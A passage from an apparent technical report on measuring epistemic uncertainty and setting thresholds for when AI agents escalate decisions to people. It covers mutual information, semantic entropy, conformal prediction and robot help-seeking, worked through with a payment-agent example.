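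Distance and density measures use past cases instead of predictions. A distance measure finds the past cases closest to the new one, often by comparing the network's internal representations of them. A density measure fits a probability distribution to the past cases and calculates how probable the new case is under that distribution. Both assume that cases that are similar by the measure call for similar predictions, as does Plaut and colleagues' distance test. They can also raise false alarms. For example, a transfer between two of the company's own accounts may be unlike anything in the records and still be obviously safe.

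Evidential learning trains one network to output a whole distribution over the error rate. For each payment, the network would output the Beta distribution's a and b instead of a single error rate, and a large a + b would mean plenty of evidence. With more than two outcomes, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. A single run then gives both the mean and the spread. Training is difficult because past invoices show whether a payment was right or wrong but not how much evidence the network should report. That amount depends on the training objective, and different objectives can give different spreads for the same data.

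### Mutual information

The most common way to turn disagreement into a number uses entropy, which for a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The unit is the bit. A 50/50 outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

Suppose M models give the distributions p₁ to p_M for the same case, and p̄ is their average. The total uncertainty is H(p̄). If someone revealed which model was right, the uncertainty left would be that model's own entropy. Nobody knows which one that is, so the aleatoric part is the average of the models' entropies. Subtracting it from the total leaves the epistemic part:

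I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

This is the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the right model. Because p̄ is the average of the pₘ, the formula can be rearranged as

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log₂ [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far pₘ is from p̄. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the models' average divergence from their average prediction, and it is zero exactly when they all predict the same distribution.

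Two pairs of models show the difference:

| Error rates from the two models | Average | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1% and 99% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

A gate that receives only the average would treat the two pairs alike.

The same calculation works with a Beta distribution in place of a list of models. Regular invoices and escrow deposits both have a mean error rate of 1%, so their total uncertainty is the same, 0.081 bits. The mutual information is 0.0007 bits for regular invoices and 0.027 bits for escrow deposits, which is a third of the escrow total. When the loss was squared error, the epistemic share for escrow deposits was 9%.

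### Conflict or ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Suppose one agent thinks every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for a type of payment. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. A second agent knows that these payments either always go wrong or never do, and thinks the two equally likely. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, even though it knows more than the first agent.

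Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic. If the second agent learned the error rate, it would know exactly what will happen, whereas the first would often still be unsure. So mutual information suits a gate that depends on how much the true error rate would reveal about the outcome, though it is a poor measure of how little evidence an agent has. What it measures is close to the value of information, but in bits instead of dollars.

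Sets of probabilities can handle complete ignorance better. One measure that Hofman and colleagues review subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. If every error rate is possible, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum. But they conclude that no way of splitting such a set's uncertainty has yet met all the usual mathematical requirements.

The results also depend on the method used to produce the spread. Wimmer and colleagues trained an ensemble and a Laplace approximation to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both methods, as it should. Almost all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose with the ensemble. The total was also about five times as high with the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble. A value of τ that suits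 one method could therefore be useless for the other.

### Measures for language models

A deployed language model is normally a single fixed set of parameters, so its mutual information is zero. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe workarounds such as training several sets of small add-on parameters and treating them as an ensemble. A company that only rents access to a model usually can't do this, so most measures use the model's output:

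- Token probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers score lower just because they are longer, and averaging over the tokens only partly corrects this.
- Stated confidence. The user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers.
- Agreement among sampled answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the measure is how well the answers match.
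- Semantic entropy. A second model groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The measure is the entropy across the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question whose answer is B. A small Qwen model answered D with a token entropy of zero, which looks like complete certainty. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. Grouping them by answer gives a probability of 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which got it right. The sampling settings probably explain part of the difference between the two entropy measures, because if D really had nearly all the probability, five draws from the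 same distribution would almost always be D.

### Ignorance or several good answers?

None of these four measures can reliably distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows several good answers. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, it may give each a probability of 1/N. The uncertainty score is then log₂ N, even though every answer the model might give is good. Semantic entropy removes the effect of differences in wording, but it still counts two correct answers with different meanings as disagreement.

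*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this on 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer and another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third was too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers scored 16 measures by how well they would choose which answers to reject. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance. These are averages over five models:

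| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The score for stated confidence fell most when questions had more than one right answer. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it fell from 0.86 to 0.30. It also fell for the newer GPT-5.4, from 0.63 to 0.48, and GPT-5.6, from 0.48 to 0.21.

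Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. They asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, but the prompt told them to give only the answer, which must have discouraged questions. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that uncertainty measures that work well on unambiguous questions become almost random on ambiguous ones.

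Separating the causes of uncertainty takes an extra comparison. The 2025 paper *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* clarifies the question and measures the uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most on questions where the paper had attributed it to ambiguity. For Llama 3 8B, the average uncertainty score on those questions fell by 37%. Another method, which Lin and colleagues credit to Yadkori and colleagues, prompts the model repeatedly with its own earlier answers. If the model has learned that several answers are good, including one of them in the prompt shouldn't change the probabilities it gives the others, but if it is guessing, its earlier guess may change them. This method gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

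The distinction determines whom the agent should ask. If the request is "pay Miller's invoice" and there are two Millers, the agent should ask the user. If it doesn't know whether escrow deposits are safe, it should ask the accounts department.

Sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict errors, scored between 77% and 92%. They need access to that activity and, usually, labelled training examples.

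### Why agents are harder

An agent proposes actions rather than text answers, and actions with similar text can have different effects. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same request to a web service can have different results on different days. Semantic entropy for actions therefore needs a task-specific rule for when two actions count as the same.

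Tools also add uncertainty from outside the model. If a supplier database is out of date, every member of an ensemble may read the same wrong account number and agree on it. The agent can't detect this error from its own confidence, but it can check a second source.

Even a good uncertainty measure can lose its meaning when it is used to decide whether to escalate an action. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems produce scores for single tokens or steps and then use them to make decisions about whole responses or runs. A high probability for the words "pay invoice 417" is evidence of what the agent will write next, but only indirect evidence of whether the payment is right.

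Combining the steps of a long task is also a problem. Small risks compound, as they did in the catastrophe model, but multiplying the steps' separate success rates is only guaranteed to give the right success rate for the whole task if the steps are independent. They rarely are, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated trajectory, meaning the agent's whole sequence of steps.

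Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent gives each a 50% chance, which is perfectly calibrated, and multiplies them to get 25% for the task. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for success rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

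*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that try to carry uncertainty forward from step to step. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at the steps that matter most, and UProp separates uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

### Measurements on real agent runs

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed at the whole task, and compared the answers with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. They tested this on HotpotQA, where the agent searches for information to answer a question in at most six steps, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks can take up to 50 steps.

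In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Agent and test | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: step count | Ranking: stated confidence | Ranking: step count |
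|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the differences were too uncertain to show which was best. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better on both measures, and Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing. Failed runs on ALFWorld tend to continue until the steps run out, so the step count is a strong baseline for predicting failure. But a gate can't use it to decide which of two payments proposed at the same step to check.

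The baseline also had an advantage in calibration, because the researchers fitted it to other runs but left the agents' forecasts unadjusted. When they recalibrated the forecasts in the same way, the calibration error on ALFWorld almost disappeared, but the forecasts still ranked the runs much less accurately than the step count did. Llama's adjusted forecast was calibrated but useless for choosing what to escalate, because it was practically the same for every run.

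Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger Google model, answered more of the HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. Its stated confidence still ranked runs better than the step count did, though the step count carried almost no information on such short runs. Whether stated confidence helps therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task.

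A single average can also hide errors that change over a run. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on HotpotQA were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. All the agents became more overconfident towards the end.

Steps were also dependent in the ALFWorld runs. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates over the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs would have no mistakes by then, but 62% had none. Mistakes were therefore concentrated in fewer runs than if the steps had been independent.

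At the first mistake in each run, the average stated confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama, but only 10% and 8% of those runs went on to succeed. Stated confidence covers every reason an action might fail, so these figures don't isolate epistemic uncertainty. But a gate relying on stated confidence would have let many of these mistakes through unless its threshold was very strict.

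The main options compare as follows, where k is the number of samples or models:

| Measure | Access needed | Cost per action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Ability to train several models | k runs, plus training k models | Errors that all members share |
| Posterior sampling, including dropout | Model parameters | k runs | Explanations far from the trained network |
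| Distance or density | Past cases and a way to compare them | Usually one run and a search or density calculation | Important differences that the comparison ignores |
| Evidential learning | Control over training | One run | Thin evidence that training didn't teach the network to report |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | One run | Confident errors; whether several answers are good |
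| Stated confidence | Text output only | One run, or a short extra one | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise |
| Agreement among samples | Text output only | k runs | Repeated errors; whether several answers are good |
| Semantic entropy | Text output, plus token probabilities in some versions | k runs and comparisons of meaning | Repeated errors; actions whose effects differ from their wording |
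| Probes | Internal activity, usually with labelled examples | About one run | Errors unlike those in the probe's training data |

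## How is the uncertainty threshold set?

The loss threshold λ is in dollars, so an organisation can compare it directly with the cost of a handover. The uncertainty threshold τ may be in bits or percentage points, which can't be compared directly with that cost. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with robots that ask an expert for help, where the uncertainty predicted for an action doesn't translate directly into the chance of completing the task. To choose τ, an organisation has to connect uncertainty to something it cares about, such as the price of asking, the reviewers' time, the stakes or the number of mistakes.

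### The price of asking

If the gate measures epistemic uncertainty as regret in dollars, Franc and Paplham's rule sets τ to the price of asking, which is $20 for the payment agent's specialist. Most gates use a different measure, but in a simple model the price can be converted into a threshold on that measure.

Suppose the agent's knowledge of some type of payment is equivalent to 100 past cases, with a mean error rate of 1%. Its belief about the error rate is then Beta(1, 99), which has a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. For a $10,000 payment, learning the true error rate is worth $22, slightly more than the specialist's fee. The illustrative τ of 1 point used earlier is therefore about right for this type of payment.

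The same τ is wrong for other cases. If the mean error rate is 0.1% and the expected loss is $10, an answer can save at most $10, so a $20 question is never worth asking, however wide the spread around that mean. A τ in percentage points matches a given price only for one mean error rate and one payment size. It is better to convert each case's uncertainty into dollars than to convert the price into percentage points once and apply the result to every case.

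### A review budget

Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and the reviewers have time for 100. The gate can rank the payments by uncertainty and escalate the top 5%, which puts τ at the 95th percentile. The units of uncertainty no longer matter, because the gate uses only the ranking.

Muric and Minton's review budget works the same way. Repeating their calculation for different budgets shows how much another reviewer would help. In their simulations, the benefit of extra review eventually became very small.

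Liu and colleagues' experiments show that ranking decision points by uncertainty can make expert help more effective. One of their robot models completed 62.8% of simulated tasks without help. The success rate rose to 65.5% when an expert policy chose the action at a random 49% of decision points, and to 72.0% when it did so at the most uncertain 49%.

A budget controls the reviewers' workload but not the number of mistakes. If 300 unfamiliar payments arrive in one day, a gate that escalates only the top 100 lets at least 200 of them through. On a day with only regular invoices, it still sends the reviewers 100. Keeping τ fixed at last month's 95th percentile avoids both problems, but then the reviewers may receive all 300 unfamiliar payments at once.

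### The stakes

To avoid escalating trivial payments such as the $20 escrow deposit, an organisation can let τ fall as the payment grows, for instance by setting

τ = $100 / payment.

The rule is equivalent to limiting the standard deviation of the expected loss to $100. The maximum spread is therefore 10 percentage points for a $1,000 payment, 1 point for a $10,000 payment and 0.2 points for a $50,000 payment. Escrow deposits have a spread of 3 points, so the gate escalates them above about $3,300. The $100 limit is still a policy choice, as is the confidence that Hill's theory requires at each level of stakes.

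*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes keeping thresholds outside the model as recorded policy. An organisation could then defer more cases in a high-risk workflow without retraining the model, and later determine which threshold applied to a past decision. The paper describes a company's own system and doesn't test whether adjusting thresholds to the stakes reduces losses.

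### Errors on held-out cases

An organisation can also set a limit on mistakes and look for a τ that meets it on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

Suppose the goal is for at most 2% of executed payments to be wrong, with 90% confidence, and there are 1,000 held-out payments and five candidate values of τ. With τ at 1 point, the gate would have executed 600 of the payments, 4 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, 4 or fewer errors would occur only 0.7% of the time, so the evidence for this threshold is strong. With τ at 2 points, the gate would have executed 800, 10 of them wrong. That error rate of 1.25% is also under the limit, but the evidence is weaker, because a true rate of 2% would produce 10 or fewer errors 7.5% of the time.

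Testing five candidate thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% allowance for error by five, so each candidate must pass at the 2% level. The 1-point threshold passes at that level, but the 2-point threshold fails.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed this approach into a general method. With the chosen confidence, every threshold that passes meets the limit, so the organisation can pick the one that escalates least. They also describe a less wasteful test, in which the organisation fixes the order of the candidates in advance, say from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. Under that test, the 2-point threshold also passes, provided the stricter ones did.

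Liu and colleagues use the Bonferroni version. They rerun whole tasks at every candidate threshold, because the expert's help at one step changes what the robot faces at the next. With the chosen thresholds, the success rate reached the target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task suite. In the other, it was 78.9% against a target of 80%.

The guarantee doesn't require a good uncertainty score, but a bad score leads to more questions. Liu and colleagues calibrated three scores in the same way and compared them on one robot model:

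| Uncertainty score | Steps where the robot asked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 49% | 72.0% |
| Entropy of the robot's action distribution | 59% | 70.2% |
| Visual distance from stored examples | 60% | 68.1% |

The procedure is meant to guarantee the target, but on one suite the distance score reached only 72.6%, well below the target of 80%. The learned predictor estimates how far the robot's action will be from the expert's, so it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

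A threshold chosen this way also has to be reset when the system changes. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's corrections and uses them later, which changes both its actions and its uncertainty scores. The researchers therefore recalibrate with new cases after every update, and the best threshold did shift from round to round.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out cases, but it produces a set of options that is likely to contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. The system first gives each option a probability, which needn't be well calibrated. The method then has four steps:

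1. Collect N past cases with known answers, from the same source as the future cases.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right option.
3. Choose an error target ε, and let q be the kth smallest score, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

q is the k/N quantile of the scores. The remaining set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, because the score of a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. With 400 cases and ε = 15%, q is the 341st smallest score, and the new case's score is at or below q with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

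If q is 0.7, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 30%. It keeps two of three options when their probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, but only one when they are 80%, 15% and 5%.

Stricter targets need more data. With a target of 1% and 98 cases, the formula sets q to the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist, so the system has to keep every option. It needs at least 99 cases to rule anything out, and with exactly 99, q is the largest score, so a single surprising case determines it. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases.

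### A robot planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In the system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If conformal prediction leaves one option, the robot carries it out. If it leaves more, a person chooses that step.

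Tasks with several steps violate the method's assumption that cases are independent. Lin and colleagues raise this problem for language-model agents in general. Ren and colleagues address it by treating a whole task as one case and giving it the score of its worst step.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often. The results on physical robots were:

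| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks: KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks: simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks: no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

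KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked less often than the simpler rule, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. In the kitchen it often couldn't, which accounts for the gap between 87% and 76%.

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planner with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. Calibration compensated for the worse model by raising the help rate to 86%, so the planner still reached 87% success.

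The guarantee averages over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too loose. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating more strictly than the target. With 400 calibration cases, being 99% sure of at least 85% coverage requires calibrating for about 89%. The guarantee also averages over future cases, so a system can meet its target while nearly always failing on a rare kind of case.

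The size of the set also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. The set contains both "heads" and "tails" for the fair coin and for the untossed bent coin. A regular invoice and an escrow deposit each have a 99% chance of being right, so the set for each usually contains only "right". A gate that escalates when the set contains more than one option therefore acts on total uncertainty, and it can miss the escrow deposit just as a gate with λ alone does.

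### KnowNo's successors

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes better use of the options left in the set by using them to decide what kind of help to request. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to assess which outcome fits the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If several options remain, the robot asks the user what they meant (a consultation). If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control (a handover).

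Yuan and colleagues compared this with a method that hands over whenever an ensemble of control policies disagrees too much. When the robot was placing a cup, people had to intervene for 6% of the steps with the new method and 16% with the ensemble. When it was inserting a block, the figures were 5% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single step of intervention, which favours their method, and they ran only 40 trials per task. But the comparison does illustrate a weakness of setting τ on raw disagreement, which is that the policies may disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work.

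*CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. It builds its prediction sets the way KnowNo does, scoring each mission by its worst step.

Conformal prediction requires someone to choose an error target instead of choosing τ directly. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) concerns robots that have to identify the object a user means. It includes a conformal policy with a manually chosen target and a policy that weighs the information from a question against the downside of asking, which is closer to a value-of-information rule.

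### Limiting the average loss

A prediction set is either right or wrong, but some mistakes cost more than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss with a known maximum B. For a payment gate, it selects the loosest τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out payments, α is the limit on the average loss, and an escalated payment counts as zero loss.

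Suppose α is $50, B is $10,000 and there are 999 held-out payments. The second term is $10, which leaves $40 for the first, so the organisation can use the loosest τ at which the gate would have executed no more than four wrong payments. With fewer than 199 held-out payments, the second term alone exceeds $50 and the gate must escalate every payment. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee also averages over the calibration data.

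The method requires that a stricter gate never increases the loss on any case. The total loss from wrong payments meets this condition because a stricter τ can only turn executed payments into escalated ones. The error rate among executed payments does not, since it can rise if the stricter gate stops mostly correct payments. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the limit.

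One repair is to replace each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Another adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this second version is less conservative, but its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only in the limit of unlimited data. *Learn then Test* doesn't need the condition, so it is the more natural choice for limiting the error rate among executed actions.

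### Who should use a prediction set?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) identifies which decision-makers are well served by prediction sets. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss is better served by calibrated probabilities, and should choose the action that would be best if those probabilities were true. Prediction sets suit someone who wants the highest payoff they can guarantee with probability 1 − α, known in finance as value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that such a person loses nothing by seeing only a well-designed set and choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff within it.

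The payment agent pays if the set contains only "right". If the set also contains "wrong", the agent hands over, because paying could lose $10,000 and a handover costs $150. With α at 5%, the guarantee may not cover the escrow deposit's 1% chance of error, even if a wrong payment would lose $10 million. The rule is therefore a poor defence against rare disasters unless α is very small, which requires a lot of calibration data.

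Kiyani and colleagues' own method, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds the sets from payoffs as well as probabilities. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave higher payoffs than other conformal methods at the same level of safety. But it maximises the average guaranteed payoff, so it can give less protection in cases where protection would lower that payoff more. Kiyani and colleagues note that finite data can't support a guarantee for every individual case, although the guarantee can hold within groups that the user names in advance.

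### Tuning λ and τ together

If the agent's probabilities were right, the expected-loss threshold λ would equal the cost of a handover, whatever the uncertainty threshold τ was. In practice, both triggers use imperfect estimates and many payments set off both, so changing one threshold changes how many payments the other trigger alone escalates.

The following figures are invented for illustration. They describe 10,000 payments of $10,000 each, in a scenario in which unfamiliar payments go wrong more often than the agent estimates. The last column adds $10,000 for each wrong payment the agent executes and $150 for each handover.

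| λ | τ | Escalated | Caught by τ alone | Error rate among executed payments | Loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 1 point | 22% | 800 | 0.51% | $73.00 |
| $300 | 1 point | 17% | 1,100 | 0.61% | $76.50 |
| $150 | 3 points | 16% | 200 | 0.62% | $76.00 |
| $300 | 3 points | 9% | 300 | 0.78% | $84.50 |

Of the 800 payments with an expected loss between $150 and $300, raising λ to $300 releases 500 when τ is 1 point and 700 when τ is 3 points. τ still stops the rest.

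Suppose the organisation will accept an error rate of up to 0.7%. One team keeps τ at 1 point and finds that it can raise λ to $300 without exceeding this limit. Another keeps λ at $150 and finds that it can raise τ to 3 points. Both are right, but making both changes raises the error rate to 0.78%. Of the pairs that meet the limit, λ = $150 with τ = 3 points produces the fewest escalations. The strictest pair has the lowest total loss, however, so limiting errors and limiting losses can favour different thresholds.

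Muric and Minton also choose their two thresholds as a pair, by simulating 900 combinations, though both thresholds apply to the same probability. *Learn then Test* can do the same for λ and τ on held-out cases, but this requires more tests. Five values of each make 25 pairs, so with the Bonferroni correction and 90% confidence, each pair needs a p-value of 0.4% or less. The third row of the table would fail even a single test at 10% if it came from held-out payments. In that row, the gate executed 8,400 payments, 52 of them wrong, and a true error rate of 0.7% would produce 52 or fewer errors about 21% of the time.

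## Why is uncertainty underestimated where data are sparse?

Even if an organisation sets τ carefully, the gate compares it with an estimate of uncertainty that tends to be least accurate where there are few past cases. The estimate can be too high or too low, but several common mechanisms make it too low. Some come from simple arithmetic and affect any system that learns from a record of past mistakes, while others are specific to neural networks.

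### No errors so far

Suppose the payment agent has made 50 escrow deposits, all of them correct. The observed error rate is zero, and so is its textbook standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of deposits. Resampling the record to create an ensemble also shows no variation, because every resample contains 50 correct deposits. Both methods therefore estimate zero epistemic uncertainty.

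But a type of payment that goes wrong 3% of the time would still produce 50 correct payments in a row about 22% of the time. It is more useful to ask how high the true error rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each payment independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

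(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

After 50 clean deposits, the bound is 5.8%, almost four times the 1.5% cut-off at which a handover becomes cheaper. The agent needs about 200 clean deposits before the bound falls to the cut-off. If a wrong payment cost $10 million, the cut-off would be 0.0015% and the agent would need 200,000 clean deposits, which it may never make.

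Even these figures are optimistic if the payments aren't independent. If the agent made all 200 deposits with one escrow firm, and a dishonest firm would have stolen all of them, the record is closer to one observation than to 200.

### When the prior stands in for data

A Bayesian agent still has some uncertainty after a clean record, but how much depends on its prior. If it started by treating all error rates as equally likely, its 95% upper limit on the error rate after 50 clean deposits is 5.7%, almost the same as the bound above. With the prior used for escrow deposits so far, Beta(0.1, 9.9), the limit is about 1%. Reaching a 1% bound from data alone would take about 300 clean deposits, so this prior lowers the limit as much as about 250 more clean deposits would. The prior has the weight of only ten cases, but it has this large effect because it puts about two-thirds of its probability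 on error rates below 0.1%.

A narrower prior can also outweigh observed errors. Suppose the agent treats escrow deposits as ordinary invoices and starts with Beta(10, 990), its posterior for regular invoices. The standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points before the first deposit, so a τ of 1 point never stops it. If 5 of the first 20 deposits go wrong, the mean error rate rises only to 15/1,020, or 1.47%. The expected loss is $147, and the agent keeps paying. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), the same five errors would have raised the mean to 17% and the expected loss to $1,700.

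*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that prior beliefs can make epistemic uncertainty artificially small without any observations. It is easy to see in Franc and Paplham's straight-line model. Before any data arrive, the epistemic uncertainty at input x is

x² × (prior variance of the slope) + (prior variance of the intercept).

Dividing both variances by 100 divides the uncertainty by 100 at every input, although nobody has learned anything.

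Mutual information depends on prior beliefs in the same way. It estimates how much uncertainty would disappear if the agent learned the true error rate, but it averages over the rates the agent already considers likely. For example, an agent that treats all error rates as equally likely has a total uncertainty of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Learning the true rate would remove 0.92 bits if that rate is 1%, more than three times the estimate, and nothing if it is 50%. For escrow deposits, the estimate is 0.027 bits, but if the true rate is 10%, learning it would raise the uncertainty from 0.08 bits to 0.47.

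In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues measured errors like these using models that allow exact Bayesian updating and are certain to find the truth with unlimited data. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, they compared the mutual information, which estimates reducible uncertainty, with the reduction that unlimited data would bring. The estimate could be far off at first because the calculation simulates future data from the model's current beliefs, which are poor when data are sparse. The error shrank as observations accumulated. They add that in some earlier experiments, assuming that *all* the current uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate.

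Some of this error is unavoidable, since no agent can work out the effect of data it doesn't have. This error makes low mutual information in a sparse-data region weak evidence that little is left to learn.

### When the model is wrong

More data can also make an agent more certain of something false. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 regular invoices were in a foreign currency, and 4 of those went wrong, compared with 6 of the other 980. The agent's model uses one error rate for all regular invoices, so it estimates a 1% chance of error for the next foreign-currency invoice, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Judging by those 20 invoices, the chance is nearer 20%, which would make the expected loss $2,000 instead of $100.

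More invoices in the same proportions don't help. After 100,000 of them, the estimate is still 1% and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.03 percentage points. The posterior is a very precise estimate of the average error rate over all regular invoices, which is the only thing the model can represent.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) cite a 2012 theorem showing that even when every model under consideration is wrong, the posterior can settle on the best of them, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Neural networks violate some of the theorem's assumptions, but the basic problem still applies to them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the shared part of the error "invisible" because comparing models can't reveal an error they all make.

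### Confidence far from the data

The units that make up a neural network can make it overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from these units become almost completely certain of their predictions far enough from the data.

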